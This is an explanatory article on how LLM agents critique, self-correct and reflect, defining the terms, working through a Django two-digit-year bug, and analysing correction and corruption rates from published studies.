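# Reflection, self-correction and critique in LLM agents: what the terms mean and what the evidence shows

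## How an LLM agent works and where it looks again at its own output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is a model run in a loop, where it takes actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and receives the results as more text. Developers use agents to repair software, search the web and operate other programs, and many developers add a step in which the model reviews its own work. Researchers call these steps critique, self-correction or reflection, and use the terms loosely. Roughly, critique means judging an answer, self-correction means revising it, and reflection means carrying notes from an earlier attempt into later ones. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether such steps improve results.

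A coding agent might have to fix a real bug in how Django, a framework for building websites in Python, reads dates. Jensen (2017) reported the bug to Django's developers on 6 October 2017 in *django.utils.http.parse_http_date two digit year check is incorrect*. An old web date format gives the year as two digits, so the program has to work out the century. Django always read 00 to 69 as 2000 to 2069 and 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999. Under the web standard Jensen quoted, a date that appears to be more than 50 years in the future must be read as the most recent past year with the same last two digits. In 2017, "69" should therefore have meant 1969, because 2069 was 52 years away, while "60" should still have meant 2060, which was only 43 years away.

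The first patch on Django's ticket moved the cutoff from 70 to 50. This fixes "69" but breaks "60", which now becomes 1960. A reviewer objected that the check should be relative to the current year, and the fix Django adopted works that way. The discarded patch is a useful example of a wrong answer because it looks reasonable and gets some of the problem dates right.

### Sampling and the context window

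Software first converts the prompt (all the text that goes into the model) into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the output ends. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

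A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often still produces different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs vary because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the software picks. After Thinking Machines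 made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

An agent run twice on the same bug report may therefore produce a fixed cutoff the first time and a comparison with the current year the second. A better second answer does not by itself show that the agent found a problem when it looked again at the first.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens that one call to the model can hold, input and output together. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a, with nothing kept between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the program around it resends the earlier messages with each call. So when an agent "rereads its patch", software places the patch in a new prompt and the model samples a continuation. Unless the developer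 uses a second model, the same parameters produce both the patch and the assessment of it.

Long jobs fill the context window. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, deals with this by replacing the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it once the conversation passes a set length (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). An agent that reviews its work late in a job may therefore be working from a condensed record of the early steps.

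### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and determines when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, uses "harness" only for the code that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. But it acknowledges that product makers use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader meaning suits the study of self-correction because any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out in its definitions.

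In Codex, the harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a closing message to the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the call, adds the result and any reasoning the model wrote before the call to the prompt, and queries the model again. This loop ends when the model returns a closing message. For the date bug, the first call might print the file that holds the parser, the next might search for existing tests, and a later one might edit the cutoff. According to Bolin, a single request can involve hundreds of calls.

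A trial is one complete attempt at a task. In *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated attempts at computer tasks, a trial starts when the environment resets and ends at success, failure or a limit on interactions. The record of a trial is its trajectory, which some writers call a transcript, trace or rollout. Formally, it is an alternating sequence of observations and actions, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, ending with an observation. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists searches, file reads, edits, checks and reversions of earlier edits among the entries in a coding agent's trajectory.

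At some point in its trajectory, an agent may produce a candidate, which is an answer complete enough for someone to judge right or wrong. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places the candidate at the earliest step at which the environment contains a complete solution, and grades it separately from what the agent finally submits. The patch that moves the cutoff to 50 is a candidate, although it is wrong, but a script that only reproduces the date bug is not. The agent's closing message does not establish whether it completed the task. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports a flight as booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

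### Four points at which the agent can look again

An agent can first look again at its output while the model is still reasoning, before it has changed any file. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, has been a standard technique since 2022. According to van Duijn and colleagues, showing a model worked examples that year raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer without being prompted to. This reasoning often includes doubts and changes of direction.

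*Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents that receive vague instructions, includes a passage of this sort from Qwen 3 Coder as it works on what appears to be the same Django bug. The model recites web standards from memory and compares several conventions for two-digit years, including a sliding 50-year window. It then returns to the problem description and the existing test, and settles on the cutoff of 70 as the fault. The resulting fix was correct. But the model had not yet produced a candidate when it wrote the passage, so its change of mind can't be measured against an earlier answer.

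After drafting the fix, the agent has something to judge. Suppose the draft sets the cutoff at 50. The context window now holds the bug report, the original file and the patch. If the agent reviewed the patch carefully, it could work through a few example years by hand and notice that "60" gives 1960. Everything it needs for this review is already in the window, and nothing from outside the model has been added since the draft.

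Running tests changes that, because the results enter the context window as an observation that the model did not generate. The prompt in *Ambig-SWE*, for example, explicitly tells the agent to explore the code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script and then consider edge cases. The value of the results depends on the test. A script that checks only "69" fails on Django's old code and passes with the cutoff of 50, so it would not reveal that the patch is wrong. A test that relies on the current date may also give a different result next year. The tests that accompanied Django's final fix avoid this by setting the clock to a fixed year.

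The last opportunity comes after a whole trial has failed. *Ambig-SWE* applies the finished patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs the task's tests. If an agent is allowed to try again after such a failure, the harness can prompt the model to explain what went wrong. The harness then resets the environment and includes the explanation in the next prompt. An explanation that the century depends on the current year would help the next trial, but one that says the cutoff should have been 60 would lead to another wrong patch.

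### Generate, feedback, revise

Experiments on self-correction usually reduce this process to a short cycle. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer and produce feedback, then answer the question again given that feedback. One round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, and the number of calls matters in any comparison with simpler methods.

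A revision can correct a wrong candidate, leave it wrong, keep a correct candidate correct, or make it wrong. The date bug can illustrate all four outcomes.

| Before | After | How it could happen with the date bug |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The draft compares with the current year; the review leaves the logic alone |
| Right | Wrong | The draft compares with the current year; the review calls this needlessly complicated and puts in a fixed cutoff |
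| Wrong | Right | The draft uses a cutoff of 50; the review replaces it with a comparison with the current year |
| Wrong | Wrong | The draft uses a cutoff of 50; the review moves it to 68, which happens to work in 2017 and fails in 2018 |

Accuracy over many tasks rises only if repairs outnumber breakages. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have made many repairs and equally many breakages, or none of either. Huang and colleagues sort answers into those that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, and those that did not change. Their "no change" group combines right answers that the model kept with wrong ones that it failed to fix.

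### Trying again without looking back

Sampling offers two ways to use extra calls without review. One is to retry. Bai and colleagues reset the environment after a failure and run the same agent again, with no text from the failed trial in its prompt. Because the output varies, the agent may succeed where it failed before. Evaluators use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent that fixes the date bug half the time has an 87.5% chance of fixing it within three trials. However, retrying can stop at the first success only if there is a way to recognise success. Benchmarks come with tests for this, but a developer with a new bug report may have no test that covers "60".

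Majority voting does not need such a signal. The harness samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one, a procedure called self-consistency. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues measured 76.7% for a single answer from GPT-3.5, 82.5% for a vote over three answers and 88.2% for a vote over nine. Voting works when different lines of reasoning tend to reach the correct answer, but it doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. It also needs answers that a program can match. Numbers are easy to match, but two correct patches for the date bug may share hardly a line of code, so a harness would have to compare what they do, such as the years they return for a list of test dates.

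### The puzzle

In the same 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer first. They suspected that, if the model is well trained and the prompt well written, the first response should already be the best available under that prompt. If the text added by a request for review contains no information about the problem, it may lead the model away from a good answer as easily as towards a better one.

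This argument doesn't rule out that a second look can help. The first answer is only one sample of what the model could produce, and a model that answers briefly may have skipped working that a second pass would include. Reasoning models do much of that working before they answer, so some of the second look happens in the first pass. Tools make a larger difference. An agent that runs its patched parser on "60" and gets back 1960 has learned something that was not in its prompt when it wrote the patch. It is hardest to explain how a second look could help just after drafting, when the context window holds only the bug report, the code and the model's own patch.

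## What reflection, self-correction and critique mean

Researchers studying whether reviewing an answer improves it have often tested different things under the same name. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reported large gains from self-correction, using a separately trained model to make the corrections. A year later, Huang and colleagues reported losses when the model that had written the answer reviewed it with no outside information. Both results can be true because the setups differed. The term "reflection" covers an even wider range of procedures, including one for simulated villagers that doesn't involve correcting a mistake.

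### Critique

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI wanted model-written critiques to help people judge model outputs, so a critique did not have to lead to a revision. They trained their models on several tasks that other researchers often treat as one. Given a question and an answer, the model could say whether the answer had a flaw, write a critique of it, or write a better answer directly. Given a critique as well, it could judge whether the critique was valid and helpful, or write a new answer that addressed it. In one example, the question is about the setting of a story about a king, and the answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the new answer adds "in the video game Minecraft".

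When asked for a critique, the models Saunders and colleagues studied wrote one even if the answer was perfect. Judging whether an answer has a flaw is a separate task, and the researchers could use that judgement to decide whether to ask for a critique. Without it, a model told to criticise Django's final date fix would still find something to criticise.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used critique to make training data for a less harmful assistant. The researchers started with prompts designed to draw out harmful content. In one example, a user requested help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then gave the model a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its response was harmful or illegal, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They next told it to rewrite the response without the harmful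 content, and the new response advised against hacking the wifi. They collected four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time. They then trained a model on the prompts and revised responses, without the critiques.

They also tried asking for the revision directly, without a critique. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The critiques from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. A likely reason is that the revision request already includes the standard. The first model, which was trained only to be helpful, can follow the instruction "remove any harmful content" without first working out what was wrong. An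 improved revision therefore does not prove that the critique was good.

### The draft, feedback, revise loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned critique and revision into a general procedure that needs no training. One model M does everything, with a different prompt p for each job. In their notation x is the task, y a draft, fb a piece of feedback, and ‖ means joining texts into one prompt:

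1. Write a draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x).
2. Write feedback on the current draft: fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t).
3. If the stopping condition stop(fb_t, t) holds, return y_t.
4. Otherwise revise, with all earlier drafts and feedback in view: y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t). Then go back to step 2.

The stopping condition can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. Worked examples in their prompts steer the model towards feedback that identifies the faulty passage and proposes a change. For example, when a program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback is that the loop is slow and the formula N(N+1)/2 would be better, and the revised program uses the formula.

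They tried the loop on seven tasks. With GPT-4, the scores were:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Maths word problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |

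The maths score is the share of problems solved, while the dialogue, sentiment and acronym scores are how often a judge preferred each version. The two dialogue scores add up to 100, which suggests that the judge chose between the draft and the revision each time. The 49-point gap is therefore the margin by which the revisions won, and revisions no better than the drafts would have scored about 50.

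Feedback mattered much more on some of these tasks than on others. With ChatGPT, sentiment reversal scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. Making code faster scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same conditions, so most of that score did not depend on feedback.

The maths result bears most directly on whether a second look helps a model, because a maths answer is right or wrong and the model gets no outside help. ChatGPT's accuracy went from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. Even if all its complaints had been justified, it would have missed roughly three quarters of its wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than five points when an outside source could tell the model that its current answer was wrong.

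The loop has since acquired other names. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Self-Refine as answering, critiquing and refining. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) calls much the same loop an evaluator-optimizer workflow, in which one agent generates and another evaluates. It advises developers to set a maximum number of rounds and to prefer a deterministic tool, such as a code style checker, where one exists. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) recommends the loop when feedback demonstrably improves the response and the model can provide meaningful feedback itself. On maths problems, feedback improved ChatGPT's answers, but ChatGPT could not provide meaningful feedback itself.

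### Self-correction

Welleck and colleagues divide the work between a generator, which writes a draft y₀, and a corrector, which rewrites it:

p(y|x) = Σ_{y₀} p₀(y₀|x) · p_θ(y|y₀, x)

The probability of a final text y is the probability that the generator writes a given draft times the probability that the corrector turns that draft into y, summed over all possible drafts. The paper calls the pair a self-corrector because together the two parts write and correct. Its title puts the prefix in brackets, as "[Self-]Correct".

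To train the corrector, they sampled many outputs for each problem, scored them and paired worse outputs with better ones. The corrector learned to turn the worse output into the better one, and the training favoured pairs where the score rose a lot and the text changed little. For maths problems, which the models answered by writing short programs, the score was 1 if the program gave the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The corrector's training therefore relied on correct answers, though it didn't see them at test time.

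On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters solved 8.6%. Applying the corrector to every draft raised this to 21.3%, and applying it only to wrong drafts raised it to 24.2%. The difference of about three points comes from correct drafts that the corrector made wrong, which were about a third of all the drafts the generator had got right.

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, stretched the term further. Their survey compares the process to medicine. The language model is the patient, a critic model makes the diagnosis, and a refine model treats either the output or the language model itself. The diagnosis may be a bare score or a written explanation. They sort methods mainly by when correction happens:

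- Training-time correction changes the model's parameters before anyone uses it.
- Generation-time correction steers the output while the model is producing it, for instance by scoring each step of a proof. They also put the ranking of several candidates here.
- Post-hoc correction revises a finished output and leaves the parameters alone.

Under this scheme, correction includes training a model on human ratings, so the category is too broad for studying whether a model can improve its own draft.

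Huang and colleagues use the narrower term *intrinsic* self-correction for a model trying to fix its answer using only its own capabilities, with no feedback from people, tools or other models. Their definition also excludes the use of oracle labels, which are the known correct answers. Some experiments compare each of the model's answers with the oracle label and end the correction loop as soon as they match, which prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In intrinsic self-correction, the model must decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

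*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition between these two, in which self-correction means using a model to refine a model's response while the system is in use, possibly with external tools or knowledge. This excludes majority voting and ranking, which select an answer without refining it. Because the two surveys define the term differently, Pan and colleagues list *Constitutional AI* under training-time correction, while Kamoi and colleagues list its revision step as intrinsic self-correction.

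Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether the first draft had a fair chance. Their categories depend on what information the revision step has and whether the draft could have used it too:

| Category | What the revision step has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same model and the same information as the draft | A model reviews its own answer from memory |
| Fair-asymmetric | Extra information that could not easily have improved the draft | Results from running the code just written |
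| Unfair-asymmetric | Extra information that the draft could have used | Web search, available only during revision |
| Oracle | The correct answer | Software ends the loop when the answer is right |
| Cross-model | A different model, which gives feedback or revises | A small trained corrector rewrites GPT-3's drafts |

Suppose a harness shows an agent the web standard on two-digit years only when the agent reviews its patch for the date bug. If the patch improves, the improvement may come entirely from the standard, which the agent could have read before writing anything. An experiment like this can show whether the whole procedure beats another method, but not whether reviewing improved the best draft the agent was able to write.

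A badly written first prompt causes the same problem. Kamoi and colleagues class Self-Refine as intrinsic but mark its first-draft prompts as weak. Huang and colleagues had already found that, on the task with required words, a fuller first prompt produced better sentences than the whole loop did. Some of the gain on that task therefore came from giving the model instructions during the loop that should have been in the first prompt.

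### Reflection

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave "reflection" the meaning most relevant to agents, which is a diagnosis and advice that a model writes after a failed trial for use in the next one. *Reflexion* describes the diagnosis as the hard part. A long trajectory may fail because of one early action, and a final "fail" does not show which action it was. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

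In *Generative Agents* (2023), "reflection" means drawing general conclusions from stored memories, and it doesn't require a failure. The paper describes a simulated village of 25 characters, each run by a language model. The harness records what each character perceives in short, timestamped sentences, and the model rates each one for importance from 1 to 10. Once the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness starts a reflection. It shows the model the character's 100 latest records and asks for three questions that can be answered from them. It then retrieves the memories relevant to each question, has the model draw conclusions from them, and stores these conclusions alongside the other memories.

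A character named Klaus must choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. Given only raw records, the model picks Wolfgang, a neighbour whom Klaus meets often but only in passing. When it also has reflections, it picks Maria, because the stored conclusions include their shared interest in research. The aim was believable behaviour, so neither choice is correct or incorrect. The word is still used this way. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, describe reflection as one of the three core components of generative agents.

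Studies of reasoning models use "reflection" in yet another sense. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) define it as whatever a model writes between two successive candidate answers in its chain of thought. They had another model mark each line where a candidate appeared, and people who checked its marking of 100 texts judged 94% of the marked candidates correct. This definition makes reflection measurable, because researchers can compare the answers before and after it. It also excludes any doubts the model writes before its first answer, so the passage in *Ambig-SWE* where Qwen 3 Coder compares conventions for two-digit years would not count.

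Guides to building agents use "reflection" for nearly all of these. In a letter in The Batch (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes reflection as a design pattern in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. He also includes running unit tests, searching the web to check a text, and having a second agent act as critic. The letter recommends *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* together as further reading, though *Self-Refine* revises a draft within an attempt and *Reflexion* carries advice between attempts.

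Such a broad label does little harm to a developer choosing what to try, but in research it can make it unclear where the information came from. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) openly uses "reflection" as an umbrella term. In the study, models invent trick questions for a psychological test, and other models judge them. Only the questions that fail go on to the reflection stage, so the model already knows which ones to replace. Even with this help, 484 of the 567 replacements that failed had the same kind of fault as before.

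### Definitions by input, output, trigger and persistence

The definitions here are based on what a step takes in, what it produces, what triggers it and what remains afterwards, so they do not depend on an author's choice of word. Critique is a judgement of a candidate output that does not change it. Self-correction is a second pass in which a model revises its own output. Reflection is text that a model writes about an earlier attempt to guide later steps or attempts.

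| | Critique | Self-correction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The task and a candidate | The task, the model's own candidate, and any critique or outside feedback | The record of an earlier attempt and a sign that it failed |
| What comes out | A verdict, with or without reasons | A revised candidate, or the old one kept | A diagnosis or advice |
| What triggers it | The harness or the model asks for a judgement | A critique, a failed test or a fixed step in the harness | The failure of an attempt |
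| What persists | Nothing, unless the harness keeps the text | The chosen candidate | The text, in the prompts of later attempts |
| What it requires | A candidate and a standard | Detection of a fault, a better alternative and a stopping rule | A failure signal, a correct diagnosis, memory and another attempt |

The last row shows where each mechanism can fail. For example, a critic that checks only whether "69" becomes 1969 will approve the patch that moves Django's cutoff to 50.

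Self-correction can fail even when the critique is correct. A model may detect that "60" is coming out as 1960, but if it responds by moving the cutoff again, the next patch will be wrong too. The stopping rule matters most once the candidate is correct, because each further round could break it.

Reflection has more requirements than self-correction or critique, and two of them depend on the world outside the model. The environment has to report failure, and the task has to allow a second attempt, which is not always the case. For example, an agent that sends a customer the wrong refund may diagnose the mistake correctly, but the money has already been sent.

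By these definitions, the summaries in *Generative Agents* are a form of memory, because there is no failed attempt to diagnose. Self-Refine is critique followed by self-correction. The first steps of *Constitutional AI* are too, but their result persists in the parameters of a new model and affects its answers to prompts that the critique never addressed.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent fails a trial on the date bug. The harness resets the code and starts a new trial, adding to the prompt only the line from the test log that reads "expected 2060, got 1960". This is a retry with external feedback, but it involves no reflection because no model has interpreted the log line. It would involve reflection if the harness also asked the model to explain the failure and added that explanation to the prompt. Shinn and colleagues made a similar distinction when they compared an agent that saw its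 previous trajectory with one that also saw a written reflection on it. If an experiment adds the log and the explanation together, we can't tell which of them helped.

Reasoning models often write "wait, let me check" and arrive at the same answer. If the model works through its earlier answer again and keeps it, it has critiqued the answer but not corrected it. If it merely restates the answer with more confidence, the passage hardly counts as a critique, because nothing in the text tests the answer against a standard. Kang and colleagues call both kinds of reflection confirmatory, and they found that over 90% of reflections in eight models' solutions to maths problems were confirmatory. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Confirmatory reflections include those that keep a right answer as well as those that repeat a wrong one, so a high share does not by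 itself mean that the checking was useless.

When a second model fixes the draft, Welleck and colleagues would call the whole system self-correcting, and Kamoi and colleagues would call it cross-model correction. The narrower label is better for anyone asking whether a model can repair its own work, because the second model may know more than the first. Two agents count as the same model if they have the same parameters. A harness can run a "coder" and a "reviewer" as two agents with different instructions but send both sets of prompts to one model. The model is then still reviewing its own output, and if the reviewer has no tools or extra information, the correction is intrinsic.

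The most common case in practice is an agent that reads a compiler error and edits its code. If the code was a complete candidate solution, the edit is self-correction with external feedback. It is also fair in Kamoi and colleagues' terms, because the compiler had nothing to check until the code existed. If the agent was still halfway through writing the patch, there was no candidate to correct, and the edit is an ordinary step in the agent loop. If the agent chose to run the compiler, the check counts as self-verification, but the error message still comes from outside the model. How much the message helps depends on the fault. A compiler will catch a missing bracket but not a mistakenly fixed cutoff of 50, because that code is still valid.

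## How to tell whether a revision step has helped

Grading the same answers by the same rule before and after a revision lets a researcher count how many wrong answers the revision corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. These two counts help predict whether the step would also work for a more accurate model or work again in another round, which the change in accuracy alone can't do.

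### The accuracy formula

Let *a* be the share of candidates that are right before revision. The correction rate *r* is the share of wrong candidates that the revision makes right, and the corruption rate *k* is the share of right candidates that it makes wrong. Out of all candidates, a(1 − k) start right and stay right, while (1 − a)r start wrong and become right. Accuracy after one revision is therefore

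a′ = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the change:

a′ − a = (1 − a)r − ak

So accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r is larger than ak. Dividing both by k(1 − a) turns this into a condition on the ratio of the two rates:

r/k > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct to incorrect candidate answers, which is 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that, at 95%, a reviser that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every incorrect one.

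A more accurate model therefore has to break a smaller share of its right answers for revision to help. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had models revise their own answers to 1,319 GSM8K maths problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers. Its revisions broke 2.5% of those and repaired 27% of the wrong ones, so its repair rate was 10.7 times its break rate. To break even, it needed 12.3 times, because it started with 12.3 times as many right answers as wrong ones. It ended with four fewer right answers. Llama-3.1-8B broke 19% of its right answers but gained 337 overall, because it started with only 230 right answers and had 1,089 wrong ones to repair. Phi's reasoning often ran into the experiment's length limit, so its rates might differ with a higher limit.

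### Two worked cases

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published all four outcomes for several models that revised their answers without outside feedback. Two of their results start from almost the same accuracy. In one, Mistral Large worked on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Multiplying the published shares by the number of tasks gives these counts:

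| | Mistral Large, satisfiability | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 76 | 87 |
| Right, then wrong | 5 | 53 |
| Wrong, then right | 76 | 51 |
| Wrong before and after | 77 | 209 |
| Accuracy before, a | 81/234 = 34.6% | 140/400 = 35.0% |
| Accuracy after, a′ | 152/234 = 65.0% | 138/400 = 34.5% |
| Correction rate, r | 76/153 = 0.50 | 51/260 = 0.20 |
| Corruption rate, k | 5/81 = 0.06 | 53/140 = 0.38 |
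| Ratio achieved, r/k | 8.0 | 0.52 |
| Ratio needed, a/(1 − a) | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Mistral's ratio was about 15 times what it needed, while Haiku's was just short. Revision switched 104 of Haiku's 400 answers between right and wrong, but its accuracy changed by only two answers. A paper that reported only the accuracies would make the revision look as if it had changed almost nothing.

A revision step with Mistral's rates would make answers that were already 95% right less accurate. It would repair about 2.5 answers in every 100 and break about 6, lowering accuracy to roughly 92%. The estimate of *k* is also shaky because it is based on five broken answers.

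Many papers report only the accuracy before and after revision, which limits how many answers the model could have repaired or broken but doesn't determine either number. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich calculates that, since only nine answers were wrong at the start, the model repaired between 0 and 9 of them and broke between 8 and 17 that had been right. The correction rate, the share of wrong answers repaired, could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%.

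### What happens after many rounds

Suppose the harness sends each revised answer back for another revision, and *r* and *k* stay the same. Accuracy in the next round then depends only on accuracy in the current one:

a_{t+1} = r + (1 − r − k)a_t

This is a two-state Markov model, in which an answer is either right or wrong and its next state depends only on its present one. Accuracy settles where repairs and breakages cancel out, at (1 − a)r = ak. Solving for *a* gives the long-run limit

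L = r/(r + k)

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and its limit by 1 − r − k. Mistral's limit is about 89%, and it would reach 65%, 78% and 84% after one, two and three rounds. Haiku is already close to its limit of about 34%, so further rounds would keep correcting some answers and spoiling others, with almost no effect on the total.

The limit does not depend on where accuracy starts. It also simplifies the threshold: revision helps if accuracy is below *L* and hurts if it is above. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, use this to decide whether to revise at all, but they call the two-state model a deliberately coarse abstraction and estimate the rates separately for each question.

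Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the fixed-rate version. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. The fixed-rate assumption suits their procedure well, because they repeated the question each round and showed the model only its latest answer. It may be less suitable for an agent that keeps earlier drafts and critiques, because the model's prompt then grows each round.

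Even with the same prompt, fixed rates are a simplification, because some mistakes are easier to repair than others. If the 76 formulas Mistral repaired were the only ones it could ever repair, its correction rate would fall from 0.50 in the first round to close to zero in the second, and accuracy could never pass 67%, far below the predicted 89%. The published counts cover only one revision, so they are consistent with either a fixed rate or a falling one.

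There is some evidence that mistakes vary in how easily models can repair them. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated code repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate stalled at 20% after one round, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude kept rising through the third, to 68% and 61%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often set the problem up wrongly or reasoned badly. Accurate models already need a higher ratio of repairs to breakages to benefit from revision, and if this pattern is general, their remaining mistakes are also harder to repair.

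The corruption rate can also change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which the model checks its answer before each revision. Over successive rounds, models became worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, so more of those answers were at risk of being rewritten unnecessarily.

### Using the threshold before deployment

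In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) turn the condition into a rule that developers should measure the two rates and run another round only if r/k exceeds a/(1 − a). They tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and one set of commonsense questions. Only o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 gained accuracy, by 3.4 and 0.6 points. o4-mini stayed level, and the other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three models that avoided a loss all had corruption rates below 0.5%.

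They also tested whether lowering the corruption rate would remove the harm. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it cut the rate from 2% to 0 and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% corruption rate can account for a loss of only about two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The same prompt made almost no difference to models that were already below the boundary. These results are good evidence that the loss came from correct answers being made wrong, but the small gain suggests that GPT-4o-mini could fix very few wrong answers.

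The 0.5% boundary is not a general rule. Mistral turned 6% of its right answers on satisfiability into wrong ones and still gained 30 points. The formula gives a cutoff near 0.5% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy and repairs a tenth of its mistakes. A less accurate model with the same repair rate can spoil a larger share of its right answers and still improve.

To apply the test, a developer needs a sample of tasks that have known answers and resemble the work the agent will do. Reitich measured rates on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, then used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the average error was under one percentage point. When they all came from one level, the error rose to 7 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that to about 4.

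Changing the reviser's input can matter just as much. Reitich told Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material from another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100. A developer who adds a new source of advice to a review step should therefore measure the rates again.

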